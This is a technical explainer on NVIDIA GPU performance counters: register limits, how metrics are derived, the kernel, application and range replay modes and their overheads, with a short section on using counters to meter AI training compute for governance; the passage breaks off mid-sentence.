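# Sampling, multiplexing and kernel replay in GPU performance counter collection

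## GPU performance counters and the tools that read them

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs thousands of threads (separate streams of instructions) at the same time. GPUs were first built for graphics and now do most of the computing behind AI. Each GPU has performance counters, which are circuits that count hardware events while a program runs, such as instructions executed, cache requests, and cycles in which no instruction could start. Engineers read these counters to find out why a program is slow, and data-center operators read them to see whether expensive chips are busy. A current data-center GPU offers thousands of events to count but can record only a few at a time, so most of the difficulty is in getting data on the rest.

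### How a GPU runs a kernel

A GPU program starts on the computer's main processor, the CPU, which sends the GPU a function to run, called a kernel. Launching a kernel creates many threads that all execute the same code, usually on different data. The programmer groups these threads into thread blocks.

The GPU assigns each block to one of its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the chip's basic processing units. The PCIe version of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-center GPU, has 114 SMs. All threads of a block run on the same SM, but according to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, any block may go to any SM, in no guaranteed order. Blocks therefore cannot wait for one another's results. This independence lets a programmer launch far more blocks than the chip has room for, and the hardware runs them as space becomes free.

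An SM runs the threads of a block in warps of 32, so a block of 100 threads makes three full warps and a fourth with four threads. Every SM has four sub-partitions, each with its own warp scheduler, registers and execution units, including the tensor cores that do matrix multiplication. A warp stays on one sub-partition until it finishes. In each clock cycle, the scheduler issues the next instruction from a warp that is ready. A warp that cannot proceed, perhaps because its data has not arrived from memory, is stalled. If every warp on the sub-partition is stalled, the scheduler issues nothing that cycle.

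A request for data goes first to the SM's own L1 cache. If the data is not there, the request crosses the chip to the L2 cache, which is larger and divided into slices. If the data is not in L2 either, the request goes to the GPU's main memory (DRAM).

Work does not always spread evenly over this hardware. In *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confined a matrix-multiplication kernel of 114 blocks to 64 of an H100's SMs, so 50 SMs ran two blocks each and the other 14 ran one. The SMs with two blocks stayed busy 1.8 times as long as the others. An average over the 64 SMs does not show this imbalance.

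### From raw counter to metric

Each SM, sub-partition, L2 slice and DRAM channel has its own small set of counter registers. Despite its name, a raw counter is a hardware event, such as "instructions executed", that software can assign a register to count. A metric is a figure that a tool computes from one or more raw counters and reports to the user.

The L2 hit rate, the percentage of requested data that was already in the L2 cache, is a simple case:

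$$\text{L2 hit rate} = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{hit}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of sectors (small fixed-size pieces of cached data) that the kernel accessed in the L2, and $N_{\text{hit}}$ is the number it found there. A kernel that accesses 10 million sectors and finds 8 million has a hit rate of 80%. The metric needs two raw counters, and the ratio is meaningful only if both count the same work. This is easy to ensure when both events have a register during the same run, and harder otherwise.

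For the H100, Wang and colleagues catalogued 2,785 raw counters and about 236,000 metrics. Much of the difference is probably because NVIDIA's tools derive many metrics from each counter. They offer four "roll-ups" over all the units of one type (the sum, average, minimum and maximum), and report each in several forms, such as a rate per second, a rate per clock cycle and a percentage of the peak rate. A single counter can therefore produce more than forty metrics. The percentages are relative to a "sustained" peak, the highest rate that typical operations could keep up indefinitely, and NVIDIA warns that a measured rate can occasionally exceed 100%.

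Roll-ups also discard information. Wang and colleagues ran another kernel on 40 SMs, 8 of them attached to one half of the L2 cache and 32 to the other. Forty L2 slices received 3.98 times as many requests as the other forty. A balanced run with the same number of requests would have had the same sum and average. The minimum and maximum would show that some slices were busier than others, but not which ones or how many.

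The same researchers traced how a count becomes a metric in NVIDIA's software:

1. The user names some metrics, and a closed-source NVIDIA library works out which raw counters they need and assigns each one to a register.
2. The software writes this assignment into the GPU through the driver, the program that connects the operating system to the chip.
3. The application launches its kernel, and the registers count while it runs.
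4. When the kernel has finished, the GPU's monitoring hardware copies the counts to a buffer in CPU memory.
5. The library computes the metrics from the buffer.

The buffer holds a separate value for every unit, although NVIDIA's tools report only the roll-ups. Wang and colleagues wrote a decoder for these values and used it to recompute NVIDIA's figures on an H20, a related data-center GPU. About 44,000 metrics for SMs and sub-partitions and about 29,000 for the L1 cache matched exactly. Computing the reported figures from the buffer is therefore plain arithmetic, and any error in a metric must come from the earlier choice of what to count and when.

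A few metrics do not come from counter registers. Some are launch settings, such as the number of blocks. For others, the profiler patches extra instructions into the kernel and counts in software, which slows the kernel much more than hardware counting does.

### Four tools and three methods

NVIDIA supplies four pieces of software for reading its GPUs, and they suit different questions.

Engineers use Nsight Compute to examine individual kernels. It starts the application and inserts measurement libraries that intercept the application's calls to the driver. When the application launches a kernel, these libraries collect the requested metrics. By default, Nsight Compute reports a short list of utilization figures, but engineers can request many more metrics, such as the instruction mix, the traffic between caches or the reasons warps stalled.

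Developers can build their own profiling and tracing tools with CUPTI (the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface), a library for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. A program can use CUPTI to collect one total for each kernel, one total for a marked stretch of work containing several kernels, or a series of readings while a kernel runs.

Data center operators use DCGM, the Data Center GPU Manager, to monitor how busy the GPUs in a fleet are. It provides one reading a second by default, and at most one every 100 milliseconds. A typical metric is SM activity, the fraction of time in which an SM had at least one warp on it, averaged over all the SMs. A value of 0.2 over one second may mean that a kernel occupied a fifth of the SMs for the whole second, or all of them for a fifth of a second. Warps that are only waiting for memory also count as active. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation calls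 such figures "interval averages, not a kernel trace" and recommends using DCGM to find the underused GPU, then a developer tool to find the cause. Both tools use the same counter hardware, so the operator has to pause DCGM's counter collection before running the developer tool.

NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, provides more basic information about a GPU's state, such as its temperature, power draw and memory in use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine such signals once a second: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between GPU and CPU. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them. On Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and later generations, NVML also gives access to some of the hardware performance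 counters through an interface called GPU Performance Monitoring (GPM).

These tools collect counts in three ways. Replay runs the same work repeatedly and counts a different group of events on each run. Multiplexing runs the work once, switches the registers between groups of events during the run, and estimates each event's total from the part of the run when its group was being counted. Sampling reads the registers at short, fixed intervals during the run and gives one value per interval.

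### Counters as meters of AI compute

An error of a few percent in a metric rarely matters much to someone tuning a kernel, but some proposals for governing AI would require more of the same measurements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators depend on developers' own figures for this. A meter on the chip could in principle check them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes "secure meters" that would count arithmetic operations, total instructions, tensor core use, memory transfers and transfers off the chip. The chip would sign the readings cryptographically, and its owner could not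 reset them, whereas users can reset today's performance counters. *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers training spread over many chips. A trusted component beside each chip would keep a running log of the FLOP the chip had performed, taken from performance counters, the kernel code or power use. Whenever the chip sent data to another chip, it would also send the log, with a separate entry for every source to prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations, sends the result to a second that does 1,000 more, and gets the result back. With a single running total, the first chip would now record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000.

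The cheapest design Ansari considers would reuse the H100's existing counters, which track FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on the chip's links, and add logic to enforce a licensed maximum. Ansari judges that on-chip metering in general still needs research and development, and that this version is the weakest against a cheating owner because the counters were meant for debugging. Rahman and Tajdari use their nine NVML signals for a more modest aim, recognizing whether a GPU is training a model at all, not how much computation it has done. Converting a counter reading into an amount of computation takes a further step. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), a paper about efficiency and not regulation, for example, estimates how much of a GPU's floating-point capacity is in use from the SM clock speed and a single DCGM reading, tensor core activity.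 An error in the counter causes roughly the same percentage error in such an estimate. If the readings were 10% low throughout a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the meter would miss $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a longer run would not reduce the percentage error, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

A dishonest owner could distort the readings by more than 10%, because they reach an inspector through hardware and software that the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that the tamper-resistant read paths and verifiable monitoring firmware needed to trust the readings do not yet exist. For this reason, Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, uses timing and memory behavior instead of the vendor's counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some future mechanism will stop owners from switching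 off the polling or altering the values. The analysis of replay, multiplexing and sampling below also assumes an honest driver and firmware, meaning that the registers count what the software assigned to them and nobody alters the values before they are reported.

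## Why a GPU cannot count every event in one run

Software can choose among 2,785 raw counters on an H100, but each unit of the chip has only a few registers for counting, probably because of the extra circuitry that counting requires. A unit already produces signals that show, for example, whether it is busy, so detecting an event takes little extra circuitry. Counting it takes an adder and a register that can hold values in the billions, and every copy of the unit needs its own. One more register per sub-partition would add 456 registers to the PCIe version of the H100.

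### Many signals, few counters

NVIDIA publishes little about its counter circuitry, but envytools' *PCOUNTER* documents the circuitry in older NVIDIA chips, based on reverse engineering. In those chips, a signal is a single wire that carries a 0 or a 1 in each clock cycle, and a counter adds up the 1s. If the wire carries a 1 whenever a unit is busy, the total divided by the number of cycles gives the fraction of time the unit was busy. The signals belong to groups called domains, each with its own clock and counters. A domain has up to 256 signals, but it can count only four events at once in one mode and twelve in a later mode that writes its counts to memory.

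Software picks the signals before counting starts. It can combine up to four of them by any logical rule, such as "A and B but not C", and count the cycles in which the rule holds, so there are far more countable events than wires. From the Fermi generation of 2010 onward, each cluster of SMs and each memory partition has its own set of domains. envytools had not fully verified its description for Fermi and later chips, and the H100 is much newer, so the figures of 256, four and twelve may not apply to it, but software still has to select a few events before a run.

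### What the configuration image contains

On a current GPU, that selection is a block of data called a configuration image. According to Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the process, the driver writes the image to the chip, and the chip's monitoring system then sets the registers of every unit to match. The L2 hit rate needs two raw counters from each L2 slice. The H100 has 80 slices, so the GPU returns 160 counts after the kernel has run, and NVIDIA's library reduces them to one percentage.

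The image also holds a schedule. If the requested events do not all fit into the registers, the library spreads them over several passes, each of which runs the kernel once with one fixed assignment. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide for CUPTI gives the example of three metrics that take three passes when collected together. The developer can save the image and reuse it for the same metrics on the same type of chip. This avoids rebuilding the configuration, which NVIDIA describes as a relatively high one-time overhead when Nsight Compute profiles its first kernel.

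### The eight registers a kernel can read

Normally the counts leave the chip only after the kernel has finished, but a running kernel can also read some of the registers itself. NVIDIA's assembly languages include eight special registers for this, PM0 to PM7. Wang and colleagues found that they form two groups:

- PM0 to PM3 accept only sub-partition events. Each sub-partition has its own set, and a warp that reads them gets the counts for the sub-partition it runs on.
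- PM4 to PM7 accept only events of the SM as a whole. The four sub-partitions share one set.

An SM has 20 counter registers (four in each of its four sub-partitions, plus four shared ones). To report true totals, a tool must have all the sub-partitions count the same four events, so the SM can count only eight different events at once. Assigning different events to different sub-partitions or SMs would let the tool count more events, but each count would then include only part of the work, and the work is often divided unequally.

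An unused SM-level register cannot count a fifth sub-partition event. Some SM figures do not need an SM-level register, because software can compute them from the sub-partition counts. For example, the hardware counts instructions in the sub-partition that executes them. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Question about smsp and sm*, the average per SM is four times the average per sub-partition.

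L2 slices and DRAM channels have their own counter registers in addition to these eight, and a kernel cannot reach them through PM0 to PM7. One pass can therefore count eight SM and sub-partition events and some L2 and DRAM events at the same time. It is less clear whether eight is the limit inside the SM, because Wang and colleagues identified the registers that a kernel can read but did not discuss whether a profiler can access others.

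NVIDIA's *CUPTI Profiler Host API* reference lists a function that returns the maximum number of hardware metrics per pass for a given chip, but gives no figures. It also warns that this maximum is theoretical and that a particular set of metrics may not reach it. To find out how many passes a request needs, a developer has to build the configuration image and call a second function.

### UnitSight and its validation

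Wang and colleagues' decoder for per-unit counts is part of their profiler, UnitSight. NVIDIA's older tools reported these counts on chips up to the Volta generation, but their replacements give only the roll-ups. UnitSight keeps NVIDIA's collection process and replaces the software that runs before and after it. Before collection, the user can pick raw counters directly from a catalog of everything the chip can count. Afterward, the decoder reads the returned buffer.

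The buffer has a segment for each kernel. Each segment has a block for each raw counter, and each block has a record for each unit. To recover the true count from a record, the decoder XORs the bits stored before profiling with those stored afterward, which gives a 1 wherever the two differ. To find out how NVIDIA computes its metrics, the researchers filled a buffer with test values, ran NVIDIA's software on it, and fitted a formula to each result.

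The exact match between UnitSight's totals and NVIDIA's on the H20 could not show that the decoder had attributed each value to the right unit, because both programs read the same buffer. Wang and colleagues tested that separately:

- For SMs, they wrote a kernel that kept different SMs busy for different lengths of time. Each thread block recorded which SM it was on and how many clock cycles it took. The active cycles that UnitSight reported for each SM differed from these records by a median of 0.0% and at most 0.2%. A small difference is expected, because the kernel's clock readings and the counter cover slightly different cycles.
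- For the L2 cache, they used the rule that maps memory addresses to slices to write a kernel that read from one slice only, and repeated the test for every slice. At least 99.99% of the counted sectors were on the intended slice each time.

Both tests are good evidence that the decoder assigns values to the right units. The SM test also compares the hardware's count of one event with an independent measurement. Wang and colleagues describe no comparable check for most other events, including tensor core activity, which a meter of AI compute would depend on.

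UnitSight can also use PM0 to PM7 to measure part of a kernel. The kernel reads a register before and after a stretch of code, and the difference is the count for that stretch. UnitSight applies this to FlashAttention-3, a kernel that computes the attention step of a language model, in which some warps load data and others do the arithmetic. Nsight Compute, which averages over all the warps, ranked memory latency and occupancy (the number of warps resident on an SM) as the main opportunities for improvement, but enlarging the memory pages in response did not make the kernel any faster. The in-kernel readings showed that the tensor cores were running at about 88% of their peak during the arithmetic and were the bottleneck. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which the tensor cores process twice as fast, cut the running time from 359 to 223 microseconds. This method locates events more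 precisely, but it does not increase the number of different events that can be counted in one run.

### Monitors that covered only some units

Older NVIDIA tools also could not always count an event on every unit, even when the event had a register. The *Performance Counters* page in a 2015 NVIDIA user guide describes two hardware mechanisms, HWPM and SMPC. HWPM could count events in any type of unit on the chip, but for many types it could observe only some of the units at once. SMPC worked only for SMs but covered all of them at the same time.

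With HWPM, the user could accept partial coverage in a single pass or run more passes until the tool had observed every unit. If coverage was partial, the tool scaled the count up to the whole chip:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{N_{\text{observed}}}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of the units that the tool observed. The estimate is right only if the work was spread evenly across the units. In the unbalanced H100 run described earlier, half of the 80 L2 slices received 3.98 times as many requests as the other half. Counting only the busy half and doubling the result would have overestimated the total by 60%, while doing the same with the quiet half would have underestimated it by 60%. Running more passes covers the remaining units, but the total then combines counts from different executions, and NVIDIA classed it as an estimate too.

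This limit has probably disappeared for the main units of recent data-center GPUs. NVIDIA's current guides define a sum as covering all instances of a unit, and Wang and colleagues recovered separate values for the SMs, L2 slices and DRAM channels. The software could have merged several passes to produce these results, but UnitSight also gets a value for every unit in the mode that reads the counters at short intervals during a run. NVIDIA rejects any configuration for that mode that needs more than one pass, so the units must have been counting at the same time. Neither source states outright that the limit is gone, and it could still apply to less common units or other chips.

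### Packing events into passes

The number of registers still limits how many events a GPU can count in one pass. Suppose an engineer wants to count ten sub-partition events and has four registers for them, PM0 to PM3. Counting them all takes three passes, with four events in each of the first two and two in the third.

Different types of unit have separate registers, so their events can share passes. If $n_g$ is the number of events requested from unit type $g$, and $r_g$ is the number of registers each such unit has, the minimum number of passes is

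$$P_{\min} = \max_g \left\lceil \frac{n_g}{r_g} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three SM-level events added to the ten sub-partition events would cost nothing, because they fit into PM4 to PM7 during the first pass. Thirteen SM-level events would need four passes, and the sub-partition events would fit into the first three of those. The real number can be higher than this minimum if some combinations of events conflict. Metrics that the profiler collects by patching instructions into the kernel also need passes of their own.

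Even a single metric can require several passes. NVIDIA's throughput metric for the SM compares many counters with their peak rates and reports the highest percentage. One pass cannot collect all of these counters, according to an answer in another forum thread, *What does "TriageSCG" mean in the metric of TriageSCG.sm__throughput*. Some of NVIDIA's tools therefore offer a reduced "triage" version, which collects only the counters that tend to matter most.

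### Why a ratio should come from one pass

How events are packed into passes also affects accuracy, because counts may change from one pass to the next. The kernel does the same calculation each time, but its blocks can run on different SMs, and schedulers can issue instructions in a different order.

Take a kernel that accesses 10 million L2 sectors in its first pass and finds 8 million of them in the cache, a hit rate of 80%. In the second pass the L1 caches happen to hold more of the data, so only 7.5 million accesses reach the L2, and 5.7 million of those are hits, a rate of 76%. If the profiler counts hits in the first pass and accesses in the second, it reports

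$$100 \times \frac{8.0}{7.5} \approx 107\%$$

which is impossible. If both counts came from the first pass, the result would be 80%, and if both came from the second, 76%. Either would be correct for that execution.

NVIDIA names this as a frequent cause of out-of-range values in Nsight Compute. The risk is greatest for kernels too short to bring the GPU to a steady state, which generally takes more than 20 microseconds, and for kernels whose work inherently varies, such as those whose threads repeatedly check a value until it changes. The tool deliberately leaves impossible values unchanged so the rest of the report stays consistent. A hit rate of 107% is obviously wrong, but the same fault can also turn 80% into 85%, which an engineer could easily miss.

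Careful packing can often prevent the problem without adding passes. Suppose that one of the ten sub-partition events is active cycles, and that the engineer wants to divide each of the other nine by it. The simple schedule of four, four and two events counts active cycles in only one pass. It also leaves two registers unused in the last pass, which is just enough to count active cycles every time:

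| Pass | PM0 | PM1 | PM2 | PM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active cycles | Event A | Event B | Event C |
| 2 | Active cycles | Event D | Event E | Event F |
| 3 | Active cycles | Event G | Event H | Event I |

The numerator and denominator of each of the nine ratios now come from the same execution. A ratio between events A and D would still combine counts from two passes.

Users of NVIDIA's standard tools choose metrics, not registers, so they have less control over which counters share a pass. NVIDIA recommends collecting fewer metrics at a time, which makes each metric's counters more likely to share a pass. Developers who use CUPTI can guarantee this by using the sets of metrics that NVIDIA defines for each chip, which each fit into a single pass.

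## Replaying kernels to collect more counters

If a request needs more events than one pass can count, a profiler can run the same work again with the registers set to different events. NVIDIA's *CUPTI User's Guide* (2013) listed kernel replay as a new feature that let tools collect any number of events. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI, calls to the interface that introduced it now return an error, and developers should use the newer Range Profiling API. Replay is still standard, and Nsight Compute offers four versions. Kernel replay repeats one kernel at a time, and range replay repeats a marked stretch of the program. Application replay and application-range replay restart the whole program for every pass.

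### Kernel replay step by step

Launching a kernel a second time does not always repeat the same work, because the first run may have changed the kernel's input. For example, if a kernel sorts an array in place, the array is already sorted on the second run. The kernel may then take different branches and move much less data, so its counts should not be combined with those from the first run. Rerunning a kernel can also corrupt the application's results. A kernel that updates a model's weights would apply the same update on every pass.

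Kernel replay avoids both problems by resetting memory between passes. As NVIDIA describes it, Nsight Compute does the following for each kernel launch:

1. It groups the requested metrics into passes.
2. It saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access.
3. It sets the registers for the first pass, runs the kernel and collects the counts.
4. It determines which part of the memory the kernel wrote.
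5. It restores that part, sets the registers for the next pass and runs the kernel again, until no passes are left.
6. It combines the counts from all the passes into one result for the launch.

The save in step 2 has to cover everything, because the profiler cannot determine where a kernel will write until the kernel has run. The restores can be much smaller. A kernel that reads 20 GB of weights and writes 100 MB of output needs only 100 MB restored before each later pass. After the last pass, nothing needs to be restored, because the memory holds what a single ordinary run would have left, and the application continues.

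If all the requested metrics fit into one pass, Nsight Compute skips the saving and restoring altogether.

Nsight Compute stores the saved copy in free GPU memory if there is enough, and otherwise in the CPU's memory. Developers who build their own replay tools can save and restore memory with CUPTI's checkpoint library, which NVIDIA introduced with CUDA 11.5. The library can also fall back on the file system. NVIDIA's *CUpti_Checkpoint* reference warns that each fallback makes saving and restoring slower. If no storage is large enough, the save fails with an out-of-memory error, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Checkpoint API* reference. Even when the save succeeds, the copy takes up GPU memory that the application may need later, so an allocation that normally works can fail under the profiler. The library therefore lets the developer keep a set amount of memory free.

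By default, the checkpoint library restores all the GPU memory that existed when the checkpoint was saved. With an optional setting, the library tests each block for changes, restores only the blocks that differ, and reuses the test results for later restores. The test takes a lot of computation, so NVIDIA recommends the setting only when the library can skip a large amount of data and will restore the same checkpoint several times.

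### What replay costs

The time to profile one launch has two parts, running the kernel and copying memory. Let $P$ be the number of passes, $t_k$ the kernel's running time, and $t_o$ the overhead of each pass, which includes setting up the registers and reading out the counts. Let $B_s$ be the number of bytes saved at the start, $B_w$ the number of bytes the kernel writes, and $W$ the copy bandwidth. For two or more passes,

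$$T = P\,(t_k + t_o) + \frac{B_s + (P-1)\,B_w}{W}$$

For a single pass the fraction disappears and $T = t_k + t_o$.

If a kernel runs for 1 ms and writes 10 GB, and a request needs ten passes, the nine restores copy 90 GB. This takes 60 ms within GPU memory at 1.5 TB/s, or 1.8 seconds if the saved copy is in CPU memory and the link to the GPU carries 50 GB/s. The table gives the total for this kernel, leaving out $t_o$ and assuming that the kernel can access only the 10 GB it writes.

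| Passes | Copy kept in GPU memory | Copy kept in CPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| 2 | 15 ms | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 77 ms | 2.0 s |

The kernel accounts for only 10 ms of the ten-pass totals. Going from one pass to two also adds a lot of time, because the second pass requires both the initial save and the first restore. If dropping one metric reduces the request to a single pass, it saves far more time than one run of the kernel takes.

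Large AI workloads tend to fill the GPU's memory, which makes replay slower. Suppose an application has 60 GB allocated on an 80 GB GPU and its kernel can access all of it. Only 20 GB of the copy fits on the GPU. The other 40 GB must go to CPU memory, which takes 0.8 seconds at 50 GB/s before the first pass. If the kernel again writes 10 GB, the nine restores take between 60 ms and 1.8 seconds in total, depending on how much of the copy of those 10 GB is in CPU memory. Nsight Compute can report the number of passes, the bytes accessible to the kernel and the bytes it backed up, so an engineer can work out afterward what took the time.

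Profiling time also grows with the number of launches, because Nsight Compute by default collects every selected metric for every kernel the application launches. NVIDIA advises profiling only the kernels the analysis needs. If a machine has several GPUs with the same chip architecture, Nsight Compute can also save time by collecting a different group of metrics on each. A separate program then merges the partial reports. In the best case, four GPUs could split 40 passes into ten each.

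### Measured overhead on a short kernel

The formula does not say how large the overhead $t_o$ is. Some evidence comes from Yao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, who built a system that plans several profiling runs of a GPU program and joins the results for marked regions of its code. To find out what each measurement tool costs, they ran a small arithmetic kernel on an H100, with 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread did 2,048 multiply-add operations, each of which had to wait for the one before. Without any tool the kernel took 37.95 microseconds. They then ran the tools separately and recorded the time that each one added to a launch:

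- CUPTI's instruction-level profiling, which counts events for individual instructions, added between 3.85 and 12.92 ms. The amount depended on which of five families of signals they requested.
- Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for recording a timeline of GPU activity, added 1.19 microseconds.
- NVBit, a tool that inserts extra code into compiled kernels, added 109.4 ms when it recorded which region of the program each executed instruction belonged to.

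CUPTI's profiling therefore added about 100 to 340 times the kernel's own running time, while Nsight Systems added 3%. An application that launched this kernel 100,000 times would normally need about four seconds of GPU time, but between 6 and 22 minutes with instruction-level profiling of every launch.

These figures are probably too high to use as $t_o$ for ordinary hardware counters, because instruction-level profiling patches extra code into the kernel, whereas NVIDIA describes the overhead of hardware metrics as very low. Yao and colleagues do not separate the time added by the patched code from the time added by the work around it, but copying memory is unlikely to explain much of the total, since the test kernel does almost nothing but arithmetic. The result does show that an overhead of a few milliseconds per launch, negligible for a kernel that runs for a second, can far exceed the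 runtime of a 38-microsecond kernel, and AI workloads contain many kernels this short.

Patching slows the kernel, so Yao and colleagues do not use times from these runs to measure the program, and Nsight Compute never takes a kernel's duration from a pass with patched code.

### Kernels that hang

According to NVIDIA, a kernel that depends on the host (the CPU and the program running on it) during execution typically hangs under kernel replay, because the host responds only during the first pass. For example, a kernel might process a batch of data, set a flag to request the next batch from the CPU program, and then check memory repeatedly until the program responds. In the first pass, the CPU program detects the flag and responds. The profiler then restores the memory and starts the kernel again, but the CPU program does not respond a second time, so the kernel waits forever.

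A kernel that waits for another kernel can hang even sooner, because Nsight Compute serializes launches, letting one kernel finish before the next one starts. If kernel A waits for a value from kernel B, B cannot start until A finishes, so neither makes progress. NVIDIA warns of the same risk in CUPTI's automatic mode, which measures each kernel separately and waits for it to finish before continuing.

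The same reasoning suggests that replay may fail for the communication kernels in multi-GPU training, which exchange data with other GPUs. Restoring one GPU's memory does not reset the others, so if another GPU sent its data during the first pass and continued to other work, the replayed kernel has nothing to receive.

### Running the whole application again

Application replay avoids the problem of missing host responses by restarting the program for each pass. In each run, Nsight Compute collects one pass for each selected kernel, and each kernel executes once, with the CPU program running and able to respond. The tool does not save or restore memory. NVIDIA also recommends this mode for GPUs with little memory to spare.

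Application replay also reruns everything else in the program, including setup and reading files. A program that takes five minutes to load a model before it launches the kernel of interest will spend 50 minutes loading over ten passes. But one set of runs can collect counters for any number of kernels. If a program normally runs for one minute, ten passes of application replay add nine minutes, whether the engineer selects one kernel or thousands. For the 1 ms kernel in the table above, ten passes of kernel replay add about 76 ms per launch with the copy in GPU memory, so application replay becomes faster after about 7,100 profiled launches, or about 270 with the copy in CPU memory.

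Unlike kernel replay, application replay collects the counts for one launch over several runs of the program, so the profiler has to match launches between runs. By default, Nsight Compute matches launches that have the same kernel name and grid size (number of thread blocks). It considers only launches from the same process on the same GPU. If several launches have the same name and grid size, it matches them in order of execution, so the third such launch in one run is matched with the third in the next.

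This works only if the program launches the same kernels in the same order every time. If a program launches one kernel a hundred times with the same grid size, and the second run has an extra launch near the beginning, every later launch in that run is off by one. The tool then combines counts from launches that may have processed different data, and the kernel's name and grid size would not reveal the mistake. AI programs can vary between runs because of random sampling, requests that arrive at different times, or a library that tries several kernels at startup and keeps the fastest. NVIDIA requires the application to be deterministic in its kernel launches and in how it assigns them to GPUs, and notes that this normally requires the whole program to be deterministic.

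With NVIDIA's *CUPTI Range Profiling API*, the developer's tool has to restart the application itself until a flag is 1, which means the GPU has received all the passes. The tool sets a pass number before each run, and keeps the same configuration image and an unfinished file of counts from one run to the next.

### Replaying a range

Application replay still runs the selected kernels one at a time, so it does not help with kernels that have to run at the same time. NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Profiling with the Latest Nsight Compute* announced range replay for such kernels, added in Nsight Compute 2022.1. The engineer marks the start and end of a range in the program. During the first run through the range, the tool records every CUDA call the program makes, from any CPU thread. It then repeats the recorded calls for each pass, saving and restoring GPU and CPU memory as necessary. Kernels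 inside the range can overlap as they normally would.

Each result covers the whole range. If two kernels overlap and the profiler counts 50 million L2 accesses in the range, the engineer cannot tell how many came from each kernel. Separate counts would be hard to get in any case, because overlapping kernels use the same caches and counters.

Range replay has several ways to fail, all of them consequences of repeating a recording and not the program:

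- The tool can repeat only the calls it supports. It reports an error if the range contains any others, which include CUDA graphs (sets of kernels that a program prepares in advance and launches as one unit) and some newer ways of allocating memory.
- The tool does not record the state of CPU memory before each kernel. If the CPU program changes data between two kernels that depend on each other, the repetition may use the wrong values.
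- After a pass, the tool tries to restore CPU memory that the GPU has written. If the program has freed that memory in the meantime, the attempt can make the program unstable.

NVIDIA therefore advises keeping ranges as narrow as possible.

Application-range replay uses the same markers as range replay, but the tool reruns the whole application for each pass instead of recording the range. The program makes the calls in the range each time, so the tool does not need to support them, and CUDA graphs work normally. Kernels in the range can overlap. As with application replay, profiling takes as long as all the runs combined, and the program has to behave the same way in each run.

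| Mode | What runs again | What the tool restores | What the result covers | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel replay | One kernel | Memory the kernel wrote | One kernel | Kernels that wait for the host or for another kernel |
| Application replay | The whole program | Nothing | One kernel | Programs that vary between runs; kernels that must overlap |
| Range replay | Recorded calls in the range | GPU and CPU memory, as necessary | The whole range | Unsupported calls; data the CPU changes within the range |
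| Application-range replay | The whole program | Nothing | The whole range | Programs that vary between runs |

Two other options are available for work that does not fit these modes well. Nsight Compute can replay an entire CUDA graph as if it were a single kernel, which lets the kernels inside it overlap. CUPTI has a "user replay" mode, in which the developer's own code repeats a range and uses the checkpoint library to reset memory between passes. NVIDIA has confirmed that the library works when the range contains only kernel launches and memory copies. Other calls may leave memory only partly restored, and the library may not detect the error.

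### Cold caches, fixed clocks and one kernel at a time

Restoring memory gives each pass the same data, but the passes can still run under different conditions. By default, Nsight Compute controls three of them, which makes the counts easier to reproduce but less like those of the application in normal use.

Cache contents are the first source of variation, because the profiler cannot save and restore them. Otherwise, the first pass would start with whatever the previous kernel had left in the caches, and later passes might start with the kernel's own data already there. Nsight Compute therefore flushes all the GPU's caches before each replay pass, which NVIDIA compares to running the kernel in complete isolation. Flushing can greatly change the hit rate. Suppose one kernel writes 20 MB and the next kernel reads each piece of it once. In the application, most of the reads may hit the L2 cache.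 After a flush, they all have to go to DRAM, so the L2 hit rate falls from close to 100% to close to zero and the kernel takes longer. An engineer who relied on the profile might try to fix a memory problem that the application does not have.

Users can switch off the flushing, but under multi-pass kernel replay this brings back the differences between passes. For kernels that are sensitive to cache state, NVIDIA recommends application replay with flushing switched off, since the preceding kernels then fill the caches as usual in every run. If the request fits into one pass, kernel replay without flushing should work about as well, because there is no earlier pass to disturb the caches.

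A GPU that has been busy for a while may run at a higher clock frequency than one that has just started, so later passes would tend to be faster than earlier ones. To prevent this, Nsight Compute tries to hold the clocks at their base frequency, although the GPU can still slow down if it overheats. A kernel that takes 1.5 million SM clock cycles lasts 1 ms at 1.5 GHz and 0.83 ms at 1.8 GHz, so a profile at the lower frequency overstates its normal duration by 20%. The instruction count stays the same, but any rate per second changes. If the kernel spends its time waiting for memory, rates per clock cycle can also change, because the ratio of SM speed to memory speed is different.

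Running kernels one at a time lets the profiler assign most counts to the right kernel, but it also removes contention between kernels. In the application, two kernels may run at the same time and compete for the L2 cache and memory bandwidth, while the profile shows each kernel running alone on the GPU. The durations in a profile therefore do not add up to the application's running time. Timing the profiled run from the CPU program does not give the running time either, because the measurement would include the time the profiler spends between passes.

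### When passes disagree

Even with these controls, counts can still differ between passes and produce errors like the L2 hit rate of 107% in the earlier example. The size of the error follows from the definition of the ratio. If hits come from pass 1 and accesses from pass 2, the reported rate is

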